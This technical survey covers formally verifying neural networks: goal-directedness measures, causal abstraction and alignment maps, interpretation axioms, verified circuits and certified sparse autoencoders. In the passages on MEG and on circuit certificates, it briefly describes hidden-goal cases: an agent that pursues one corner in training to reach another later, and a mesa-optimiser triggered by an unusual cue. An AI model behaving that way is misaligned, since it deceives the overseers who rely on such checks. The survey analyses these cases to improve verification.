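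Some of their examples are weaker than others. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, a stone that "craves" cheese, and a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. Random and optimal behaviour are indistinguishable in all three cases, which they present as a problem for MEG. But if every action has the same expected utility, MEG allows only a random model of behaviour, and the score is 0 whatever the system does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the score is 0 when the cheese is missing, but object that 0 is also the highest score available there. That seems harmless, since MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none.

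Granularity is a harder problem. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger, and these goals predict the same movements unless we test them in the right situations. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect an outcome T only through intermediate variables S, then the decision is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. A mouse that seeks cheese in order to survive will therefore appear at least as goal-directed towards cheese as towards survival, so MEG alone can't show which is its final goal. The algorithm in "Discovering Agents" could, but only if someone can cut the link between cheese and survival and tell the mouse that it's cut.

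Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese, where each one's best move depends on the other's. Some models allow for this, but the time needed to solve them can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't show that there is no fact to compute, just as the difficulty of verifying a large network doesn't show that its properties are undefined.

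Their remaining argument concerns attempts to detect goal-directedness inside a network. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) start from the ratio of two probabilities. The first is the probability of getting a policy by picking a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. The second is the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. If these are one in a thousand and one in a million, the ratio is 1,000. In a variant, only a few states carry a reward, which should favour policies that plan further ahead.

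For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced this with a rough analogue. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B either on every token of a text or on a few random ones, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their activations. The classifier also worked on models trained with another dataset. But it detects how the models were trained, and showing that a model was trained on few tokens falls well short of showing that it is goal-directed.

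Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the same goal can take many different forms inside a network, so there may be no common trace to find. As evidence, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, and a classifier that reads raw weights must work for every order. Xu and Rivera's classifier used the activations of copies of a single model, which avoids much of this problem.

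The argument is convincing against the idea that a system has one degree of goal-directedness, independent of how we model it. Orseau and colleagues would agree, since they call their own definition relative and their probabilities subjective. The argument is less convincing against a score for a stated environment, set of variables and class of goals, because two people who agree on those will calculate the same number. Robustness proofs also depend on the choice of δ, but they remain informative for almost any δ, whereas changing the class of goals reversed the verdict on the triangle that switched balloons. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject these measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. They would rather observe systems in realistic simulations with several agents. For a verifier this would be a step backwards, because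 a simulation only tests the situations it contains.

### What a verifier would need

A verifier needs the network, a model of its environment, and the goals to consider. Given these, some of the definitions can be written as familiar verification queries.

Optimisation power is probably the easiest of these definitions to verify. Someone ranks the outcomes and calculates once how good an outcome must be to fall in the best 1/256. "From every starting state in X, the system achieves at least 8 bits" then means that the final outcome is always at least that good. This is a closed-loop property like those in the control benchmarks. Flint's definition is close to what researchers already prove with Lyapunov functions. For the controller that halves its distance to zero, one query over four steps can show that the system gets within 0.25 of zero despite the pushes, and another over a single step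 can show that it stays there.

The adaptation test can also be checked if p and q are inputs to the network that controls the mouse. With p fixed at 0.75, the network should choose right for every q above, say, 0.6 and left for every q below 0.4. With p fixed at 0.5, its choice doesn't affect where the mouse ends up, so it should choose the same way for all q. A network that passes responds to where the cheese is only when its choice makes a difference. These ordinary input-output queries capture the central idea of "Discovering Agents", though they don't cover every intervention in the paper.

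MEG is harder to verify, because it is an average over situations, while verifiers prove statements about every situation in a set. A high score is also easier to prove than a low one. Since MEG takes the maximum over models of behaviour, a single utility function that predicts the network well is enough to prove that the score is at least some value. To prove that a network is not very goal-directed, we have to bound the score for every utility function in the class. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm for unknown goals can't do this, because it yields only lower bounds. The calculation is much easier for a single known goal, since there is just one number to tune, and improving it step by step leads to the true maximum.

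All of this assumes a usable model of the environment. One exists for a small grid, but nobody has one for the people and computers that a language model interacts with.

Even with a perfect environment model, these proofs could not show whether a network searches, because a chess program and a lookup table that plays the same moves get the same scores. Only the version of the adaptation test that includes how the system was created can distinguish them, and its result describes the designers or the training algorithm.

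For some purposes this doesn't matter, since a table that always picks the most harmful action is as dangerous as a planner that does. But it matters when a system's behaviour changes outside the situations we model. If the environment model covers only the training episodes, the agent that goes to corner A during training to reach corner B later gets the same MEG score as one that really aims for A. To distinguish them, the model would have to include the later episodes and whatever cue the agent uses to recognise them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a change of situation can change the score, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different action at the start leads them to different places. They suggest that reverse-engineering the algorithm a network has learned might reveal its goals more reliably. They also hope to apply MEG to utility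 functions that take a network's hidden activations as input, which would make the score depend on more than behaviour.

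## When a network implements an algorithm

Even if researchers agreed on a list of algorithms that count as optimisation, such as tree search and gradient descent, proving that a network optimises would still require showing that its weights implement one of them. That requires a criterion for when weights implement an algorithm, and it is already hard to define when two readable programs implement the same one.

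### When two programs are the same algorithm

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that there is no equivalence relation that groups programs by their algorithm and not just by the function they compute. The logician Richard Shore had asked for such a relation to make precise the usual view that algorithms are more abstract than programs, since many programs can express the same algorithm.

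One example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The modern version divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder. For 21 and 6, the remainder is 3, and since 3 divides 6 exactly, the answer is 3. Euclid's own version only subtracts. It reduces 21 to 15, 9 and 3, then 6 to 3, and stops because the numbers are equal. Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, although subtraction takes more steps. Another variant replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. Its intermediate numbers can all differ from those of the division version, but it has the same name.

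Whether two programs implement the same algorithm also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose program P reads the output of program Q. We could store Q's whole output first, or rerun Q each time P needs another character. In the case Blass and colleagues describe, storing the output is faster, but rerunning Q saves memory. Someone whose computer has very little memory would call these different algorithms, while someone with plenty might see only an implementation detail.

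Even for one person with one purpose, being the same algorithm may not be an equivalence relation. Insertion sort builds a sorted list by putting each new item in its place. One of the three researchers sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and merging the stacks. This is insertion sort if there is only one stack, and merge sort if each stack holds one paper. A slight change in the size of the stacks hardly seems to change the algorithm, but a series of slight changes turns insertion sort into merge sort. Under an equivalence relation, if each program in the series is equivalent to the next, the first and last are equivalent too, so insertion sort and merge sort would have to count as the same algorithm.

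*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) covers only functional programs. It defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps in a run, so two differently written programs can express the same algorithm.

A verifier can name one algorithm, at a stated level of detail, and check whether the network implements it, without answering Shore's question in general. The chain of sorting programs is more of a problem for defining "optimisation". The chess program that evaluates fewer and fewer moves forms a similar chain, so any definition will separate two programs that are almost the same. That is acceptable in a specification, as long as nobody attaches much importance to cases near the boundary.

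### Whether a rock computes

We can compare two programs by reading them, but a network contains only unlabelled numbers. The states of a physical object are unlabelled too, and some philosophers have argued that this makes it far too easy to match an algorithm to an object. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states by fixed rules.

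An automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock warms in the sun from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and 13. If we label 10 and 12 degrees as A, and 11 and 13 as B, the rock passes through A, B, A and B, just as the automaton does. John Searle similarly wrote in "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" (1990) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

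David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that such labels fit only the states that occurred. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move to a B state whenever it was in an A state, including in situations that never arose. But if a cloud had kept the rock at 10 degrees, it would have stayed in A.

Chalmers found that this condition was still too weak, because a system with a clock and a dial can satisfy it for any automaton that takes no inputs. He therefore considered automata whose states have several components, and required each component to correspond to a separate part of the system, with the right causal relations between the parts.

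### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal version of this reply. It compares causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that we can represent any algorithm as a causal model. We can do the same for a network by treating its activations as the variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a causal model with a few readable variables is a faithful simplification of one with many. Researchers have also applied the theory to weather and brains, but they can test it much more strictly on networks, where they can measure and set every activation exactly.

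The main test is the interchange intervention. We run a system on one input, the base, but set one of its variables to the value it has when the system runs on another input, the source.

Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers x, y and z by computing S = x + y and then S + z. For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we run the algorithm on the base input but set S to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If a network implements this algorithm, some part of it must correspond to S, so that replacing that part's value on the base input with its value on the source input also changes the output from 6 to 12.

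Passing one such test is weak evidence. Imagine a network that computes T = y + z first and then adds x. T is 5 for the base input and 11 for the source input. If we mistake the unit that holds T for S and make the replacement, the output is 1 + 11 = 12, which is what the algorithm predicts. This is a coincidence, due to every number in the source being 3 higher than in the base. If we use (4, 5, 9) as the source instead, S is again 9 and the algorithm again gives 12, but T is 14 and the network gives 15. The condition therefore has to hold for all pairs of a base x and a source x′:

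A(x; V ← V(x′)) = N(x; H ← H(x′)).

Here A is the algorithm, N is the network, V is one of the algorithm's variables, H is the part of the network matched to V, and the arrow means "replaced with". The same must hold when we replace several variables at once.

H doesn't have to be a single unit. Suppose a network has two hidden units, p = x + y + 3z and q = x + y − z, and outputs (p + q)/2. Neither unit corresponds to S, because replacing p alone gives 13.5 and replacing q alone gives 7.5. But we can recover S as (p + 3q)/4 and z as (p − q)/4. This change of variables is an example of an alignment map. It has to be reversible so that we can translate the activations into the new variables, replace one, and translate back.

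For the base input, p = 12 and q = 0, so S = 3 and z = 3. Replacing S with 9 and translating back gives p = 18 and q = 6, and the output is 12. For every pair of inputs, the new activations are p = S′ + 3z and q = S′ − z, where S′ is the value from the source, so the output is always S′ + z. This proves an internal property of the network for all inputs, though the network is tiny and we chose its weights.

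The claim that some linear alignment map passes the test is less fragile than a bound on one activation. It stays true if we rescale p without changing the function, because we can undo the rescaling in the map. It also stays true if we reorder the units, or if we replace a ReLU with the two-unit version described earlier, since the two new activations always add up to the old one plus 2.

Researchers call the relation a constructive abstraction when each variable has its own separate set of units. This closely resembles Chalmers's requirement. When the relation uses an alignment map, they call it a distributed abstraction, and the parts only have to be separate after the change of variables.

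In practice, researchers guess an algorithm, then train the alignment map by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after interchange interventions match the algorithm's. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of test cases in which the outputs match.

### Alignment maps of unrestricted power

The definition doesn't require the alignment map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a distributed abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

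- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. The paper proves that this is almost surely true of transformers with random initial weights, if we treat their numbers as exact.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one left over in each layer.
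- The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions that use values from actual runs, as the ones above do.

The network with units p and q doesn't meet the second assumption, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations. But if its weights were slightly uneven, so that every input produced different activations, we could align it with the wrong algorithm, the one that computes T = y + z first. The map can identify the input from the activations, calculate T and output it as one of the new variables. When we replace T with 14, the new variables may form a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. The map can translate this combination back to any unused setting of the activations from which the network outputs 15. The network then passes every test, even though the map computes T and the network never does.

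The specification "the network implements algorithm A" would then be true of every network that computes the same function as A and meets the other assumptions, so it would be little more than an input-output property. A large enough network that sorts would implement both selection sort and merge sort. Since we can describe any function as a search, every large enough network would also implement a search.

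Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find such maps in practice. In one task, the network receives four short lists of numbers and has to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. They tried to align a three-layer network with an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the equalities are easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% even on a network with random weights.

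Another experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, in versions with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to predict the next word of a sentence. In a typical one, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, recording whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The randomly initialised models couldn't do the task, so the maps themselves must have learned to do it.

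The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. An algorithm that first copies one of the four lists, then does everything else in a single step, reached only about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. In the mango task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. The experiments therefore show that high accuracy means little if the map is powerful enough, but not that researchers can easily align any network with any algorithm.

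### Several explanations of one network

Incompatible explanations can fit the same network even without such powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search nearly all the possible explanations. Their first network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. We can compute this as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such algorithms among short logical formulas.

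They tested two of the 56 algorithms on a network with two hidden layers of three units each. Both matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to match them to its units. They also looked for circuits that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed. They found 85, with an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates.

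A unit can have more than one interpretation. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes ReLU(a + b) has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "a or b" if we count both 1 and 2 as true, and "a and b" if we count only 2 as true. Later units may rule out one of these interpretations, but when a network has more units than it needs, many combinations of interpretations remain possible.

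When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for complete algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

XOR is an extreme case because, apart from added noise, it has only four inputs on which two explanations could differ. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Richer tasks may therefore rule out more explanations, but probably not all the wrong ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams that published seemingly valid but inconsistent mechanisms for the same model.

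A specification can tolerate some cases where a network matches more than one algorithm. "The network implements A" and "the network implements B" can both be true, for example because the network contains two circuits that do the same job. But if a network matches both a search and a fixed set of rules, a proof that it matches the search is much less informative, because we wouldn't know which of the two better predicts what the network will do on inputs the proof doesn't cover.

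### Restricting the alignment map

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. A specification can easily include this restriction, which rules out the worst abuses. On the mango task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training, which suggests they were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task themselves.

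Linear maps also miss anything that a network stores non-linearly. The paper cites evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. This matters most when we want to prove that a network doesn't run a search, because the search might be there in a form that no linear map can isolate.

Another remedy is to require that a map trained on some inputs also works on others. This would have ruled out the maps that failed on new names. A formal proof that a map works on every input does not replace this requirement, because the theorem guarantees that such a map exists. Generalisation is good evidence because of how people found the map, and a specification that covers only the finished map and the network omits how it was found.

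Limiting the map's complexity is probably the most promising idea. If a map is much too simple to solve the task, the network must be doing most of the computation. The map for p and q contains only a few coefficients, while the map that aligned the wrong algorithm had to identify every input and calculate T for it.

Simplicity is hard to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and no general method can compute the last one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recommend explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. This criterion would count against a map with many special cases that we could delete with little loss of accuracy.

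Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can identify a single correct explanation. They ask why we should reject a completely different explanation for having one more node. This objection is weaker against a specification, which only needs to limit complexity and can allow several maps within that limit. Someone still has to choose the limit, and Sutter and colleagues note that earlier research on probes (small models trained to read information from activations) never settled the same question. A sensible check is to try the permitted maps on networks with random weights. If they succeed there, as the non-linear maps did, the limit is too high.

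### Axioms for mechanistic interpretations

Interchange interventions check a network's outputs, but don't directly check whether its intermediate states match the algorithm's. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms for checking both. The axioms compare a network t with a readable program h, both divided into the same number of steps. A function α_i translates the network's activations after step i into the program's values, and a function γ_i translates the program's values back into activations.

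Let T_i(x) be the network's activations after step i, H_i(x) the program's values after step i, h_i the program's step i on its own, and R_i the rest of the network after step i. For inputs x drawn from some distribution, each of these equations must hold with probability at least 1 − ε:

- Prefix equivalence: α_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(x). The network and the program agree after every step.
- Component equivalence: α_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(α_{i−1}(T_{i−1}(x))). Each step of the program agrees with the network's when it starts from the network's own state.
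- Prefix replaceability: R_i(γ_i(H_i(x))) = t(x). If the program does the first i steps and the network does the rest, the output is unchanged.
- Component replaceability: R_i(γ_i(h_i(α_{i−1}(T_{i−1}(x))))) = t(x). If the program does only step i, the output is unchanged.

Errors can accumulate across steps, so checking each step separately isn't enough. In the worst case, each of 20 steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, and the whole program may not agree with the network on any input.

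Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a network that seems to try out candidate solutions. They trained a small transformer on 2-SAT, a logic puzzle like 3-SAT but with two statements per clause, using puzzles with ten clauses and up to five variables. It correctly classified 99.76% of the test puzzles as solvable or unsolvable. Its first block appears to collect the two statements of each clause in one place. In the second block, 34 hidden units respond to whether particular true/false assignments to the variables solve the puzzle. A high activation in any of these units makes the network answer "solvable".

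Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the network can check them all at once by brute force. This comes close to the 2019 definition of an optimiser, but the network outputs only whether some assignment works, not which one.

The researchers compared two interpretations of the 34 units. In the simpler one, a unit is active if any of a certain set of assignments solves the puzzle. The other uses decision trees, in which some assignments can also make a unit less active. The table gives 95% confidence upper limits on the error rates for this step.

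| Axiom | Simpler interpretation | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence (same hidden state) | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Prefix replaceability (same output) | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simpler interpretation preserves the output better but describes what the hidden units do less accurately. If the researchers had checked only the output, they would have preferred it. This is a strong argument for including intermediate states in a specification.

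The results also depend on which differences α ignores. Palumbo and colleagues reanalysed a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. An existing explanation matched the network perfectly when they treated intermediate states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they instead compared the states after rounding to one decimal place, one step failed on every test input.

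The axioms don't solve the problem of unrestricted maps either. If no layer loses information about the input, α_i could recover the input and apply the program to it, and γ_i could return any activations that lead to the right output. All four axioms would then hold without error for any program that computes the same function. The 2-SAT result is informative because its maps are simple. For example, α only checks whether the activation of each of the 34 hidden units exceeds 0.5.

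These error rates are statistical estimates from test inputs. For a proof, we would replace "with probability at least 1 − ε" with "for every x in X". The 2-SAT interpretation would then fail, since its account of the hidden units is wrong for a sizeable share of puzzles. To prove something, we would have to improve the interpretation, restrict X, or claim less about the hidden units.

### Writing the criterion as a query

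Once we have fixed the algorithm, the alignment map and the input set, we can express the interchange condition as an ordinary verification query. We run the first part of the network on the base and source inputs and apply the map to their activations. We then take one variable from the source and the others from the base, map the result back to activations, and run the rest of the network. If the map is linear, these steps add only weighted sums, so the whole procedure is a network. If the algorithm can also be written as a small network, a verifier can search for a pair of inputs on which the algorithm's output differs from the procedure's, using the construction that Boetius and Leue developed for properties that compare several runs.

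For the adding network, the solver checks whether any x, y, z, x′ and y′ in the chosen range make the patched output differ from x′ + y′ + z. The source's third number, z′, can also vary but should have no effect. The result is "unsat" if the arithmetic is exact. With rounding, we would need to allow a small difference.

For a larger network, the query has twice as many inputs as a robustness query and must cover pairs of inputs that may be very different from each other. An algorithm with several variables also needs a query for each combination of variables we might replace, or up to 2^k − 1 queries for k variables. A non-linear map adds its own units to the problem. These queries only check a map that someone has already found.

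## Proofs about a network's mechanism

The easiest claim to check about a network's mechanism is that a subset of its components, called a circuit, accounts for its output, whatever algorithm those components implement. To test this, researchers set the activation of every other component to a constant, often zero or the component's average over a dataset, and check whether the output stays about the same.

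Researchers usually check whether a proposed circuit matches the network on only a sample of inputs, which can mislead. Suppose someone proposes h1 alone as the circuit in a two-unit network with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2. At x1 = 0, x2 = 0.5, h2 is 0, so the circuit and the network both output 0.5. At x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0, the circuit still outputs 0.5, but the network outputs 1.

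### Circuits with guarantees

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the sample with a continuous set of inputs Z. Let N be the network, R everything outside the circuit, and a the constants that replace R's activations. The circuit is input-robust with tolerance δ if

‖N(z; R ← a) − N(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

In the example, if x1 stays within 0.1 of 0 and x2 within 0.1 of 0.5, then x1 − x2 is at most −0.3. h2 is therefore always 0, and h1 is an input-robust circuit with δ = 0. If we widen both margins to 0.3, x1 − x2 can reach 0.1, so δ must be at least 0.1. Over the full range from −1 to 1, δ must be at least 2.

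Setting components to zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, because a component may never be zero in ordinary use. A second guarantee therefore lets R take all the values it could have on other inputs. For a reference input x, the circuit is patching-robust if

‖N(x; R ← R(z)) − N(x)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Here, researchers replace everything that shouldn't matter and require the output to stay nearly the same. This reverses the interchange intervention used to test causal abstraction, where they replace a variable that should matter and predict how the output changes.

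Patching robustness is also less sensitive to how someone writes the network. As we did with h1, we can rewrite h2 as ReLU(x1 − x2 + 2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) − 2. Setting both new units to zero would lower the circuit's output by 2, which could break its input robustness. But if both units take their values from the same run, they always add up to the old h2 plus 2, so patching robustness is unaffected.

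Neither guarantee is a standard verification query, because each compares the network with an altered version of itself. The paper therefore places the network and a copy of its circuit side by side in one larger network, which it calls a siamese encoding. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the copy's activations outside the circuit are constants. For patching robustness, the halves receive different inputs, and the copy takes those activations from the full network. In both cases, the output condition limits the difference between the circuit's output and the network's. An ordinary verifier such as α,β-CROWN can then attempt the proof without special support for circuits.

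To find a circuit, a greedy algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It leaves a component out only if the verifier proves that what remains still agrees with the network. The researchers compared this, on four image datasets, with a version of the algorithm that checks agreement on sampled inputs instead of proving it. The components were single units for MNIST (handwritten digits). For the other datasets, they were convolutional filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different places. The table gives averages over 100 circuits per dataset.

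| Dataset | Circuit size (sampling) | Share of these that are robust | Circuit size (verified) | Time (verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits are robust by construction, because the algorithm accepts a removal only with a proof. The more informative results are that most of the sampled circuits failed on inputs close to the images used to find them, and that the robust circuits were only slightly larger. But sampling took less than a second per circuit. Results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting components to zero or to their averages were patching-robust, and the verified circuits were about the same size but took up to 90 minutes to find.

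The input sets are small neighbourhoods like those in the verification competition, so a certificate covers only slight changes to a batch of images, not the whole task. A perfectly robust circuit can therefore leave out a component that does nothing on the certified inputs, even if that component is a mesa-optimiser that controls the network's behaviour when an unusual cue appears.

### How small a circuit has to be

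A circuit that contains the whole network always matches the network's output, so a circuit is informative only if it leaves out some components. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four grades of minimality and illustrates them with a network of six logical components. The first component computes x2, the second and third both compute x1, the fourth and fifth both compute whether exactly one of x1 and x2 is true, and the sixth is always false. The output is true if an odd number of components are true. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x2.

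- A circuit is quasi-minimal if there is at least one component whose removal breaks the agreement. The whole network qualifies, because removing component 1 changes the output, although component 6 is useless.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks the agreement. Components 1, 2 and 3 qualify, but we could still remove 2 and 3 together.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks the agreement. Components 2 and 4 qualify.
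- It is cardinally minimal if no circuit that agrees with the network has fewer components. Component 1 alone qualifies.

Stronger grades of minimality generally require more calls to the verifier. Binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of calls that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. To find a locally minimal one, the algorithm may have to go through the components repeatedly, so the number of calls can grow with the square of the size.

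The greedy algorithm finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The logical example violates this condition, because component 1 alone agrees with the network but components 1 and 2 together don't. The paper proves that the condition holds for circuits required to be both input-robust and patching-robust, provided that the patching values cover the whole input set and that any mixture of reachable activations is also reachable. Even the two-unit network fails the mixture requirement, because h1 and h2 can each reach 2 but no input makes them both exceed 1.

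Finding the smallest possible circuit requires a different method. Suppose the verifier shows that leaving out units 5 and 9 together always breaks the agreement. Every faithful circuit must then contain at least one of them. If we collect many such groups, the size of the smallest set that includes a member of each group is a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In experiments with groups of up to three components, some of the greedy algorithm's circuits matched this limit, so no smaller faithful circuit exists.

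A minimal circuit may not be unique. In the logical example, combining component 2 or 3 with component 4 or 5 gives four different subset-minimal circuits, while the network computes all six components. The certificate shows that a circuit is sufficient for the output, but not that the network produces its output only through that circuit.

### Certified replacement networks

Even a small circuit can be hard to interpret. In language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a replacement network whose parts are easier to label.

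Language models keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes this list H at one layer and rebuilds it from a much longer list of features:

SAE(H) = W₂ · φ(W₁ · H + b₁) + b₂ ≈ H.

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The function φ, often a ReLU, leaves most features at zero. For GPT-2, H has 768 numbers and the SAE has 24,576 features. A transcoder has the same form but approximates the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's numbers separately. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. People then use the labels of the active features to describe what the original model is doing.

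Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how well such descriptions hold up when the wording of a sentence changes slightly. In one example, they gave Google's Gemma 2 2B a question about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features on the word "culture" concerned biology. They then reworded the question, for instance by changing "someone" to "somebody", and computed the smallest box containing the activations that the rewordings produced. They found a point in this box where none of those four features was in the top eight. That point may not correspond to any real sentence, because they searched the whole box and not just the activations of actual rewordings.

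They then asked how far an SAE can differ from the model anywhere in such a box. An SAE is δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations if, for every H in the set and every position j,

|H_j − SAE(H)_j| ≤ δ.

For a transcoder, MLP(H) takes the place of H, and the transcoder takes the place of the SAE. The verifier subtracts the replacement network's output from the original's and tries to prove that every entry of the difference lies between −δ and δ. This encoding resembles the one for circuits, except that the replacement network has its own weights.

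Verifying this for so many features would normally take a lot of computation, but an SAE has only one nonlinear layer, between two linear ones. Once the range of each feature is known, Ladner and Althoff replace the nonlinear layer with a linear approximation and an error term, then multiply everything into a single 768-by-768 matrix. The median time to verify a layer for one sentence was about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. They repeated the proof for different values of δ to find the smallest that the verifier could establish, which is an upper bound on the true gap, and used attacks to find the largest difference they could produce, which is a lower bound.

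At GPT-2's first layer, Ladner and Althoff could prove that the SAE is typically accurate to within 1, which is roughly as much as the rewordings could change the residual stream. The proven error bound grew in later layers, where they think it is arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. The errors found by attacks also grew, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase. They found the same trend in SAEs for Llama and Gemma models.

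The proofs rely on CORA, which reported some false properties as proved in the 2025 competition. Ladner and Althoff used the proof assistant Lean to check the steps they had added, but the soundness of the whole certificate still depends on CORA.

Existing SAEs are trained to be accurate on ordinary text, so Ladner and Althoff also retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE to make the proof tighter, adding a penalty for the size of the set of possible errors. The provable δ fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74.4 to 13.9.

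This improvement depends on the size of the boxes. When every sentence got a box with the same radius, the median δ changed as follows:

| Radius | Original SAE | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

After retraining, the guarantee was nearly three times worse close to the original sentence. Ladner and Althoff suggest that retraining makes the SAE more stable under rewording at the expense of some accuracy on the original text, as often happens when networks are trained to resist attacks.

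Even with retraining, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably remained in the top 20 throughout the box. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is unstable, since 21% of the smallest rewordings changed its next-token prediction. But the true number of stable features may be higher, because the method treats each feature's range separately. It counts a feature as stable only if fewer than 20 others could ever exceed its lowest value, without checking whether those others could all be high at once. Interval arithmetic had the same weakness on the two-unit network.

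A low δ doesn't guarantee a readable description either. The small network that outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always reproduces its input exactly. An autoencoder with one such pair of features for each of the 768 numbers in the residual stream would have δ = 0 and only 1,536 features, but they would be no easier to understand than the original numbers. Requiring sparsity rules out this case, since about half of the features would be active at any time. However, the certificate doesn't cover the labels, and Ladner and Althoff's framework can't reveal a concept for which the replacement network has no feature.

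The proofs also cover only one layer at a time, starting from a box around activations observed at that layer. To cover the whole model, the verifier would have to prove that every possible output of one layer fits into the box assumed for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this. Enlarging them makes the guarantees much weaker. In the fixed-radius tests, increasing the radius fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, raised the retrained SAE's median δ from 95 to about 18,000. Ladner and Althoff hope to close the gap with tighter verification and by retraining parts of the model as well as its SAEs.

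### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a description of a model's mechanism to shorten a proof about the model's accuracy. If the description is right, the proof should be able to skip cases without weakening the guarantee much.

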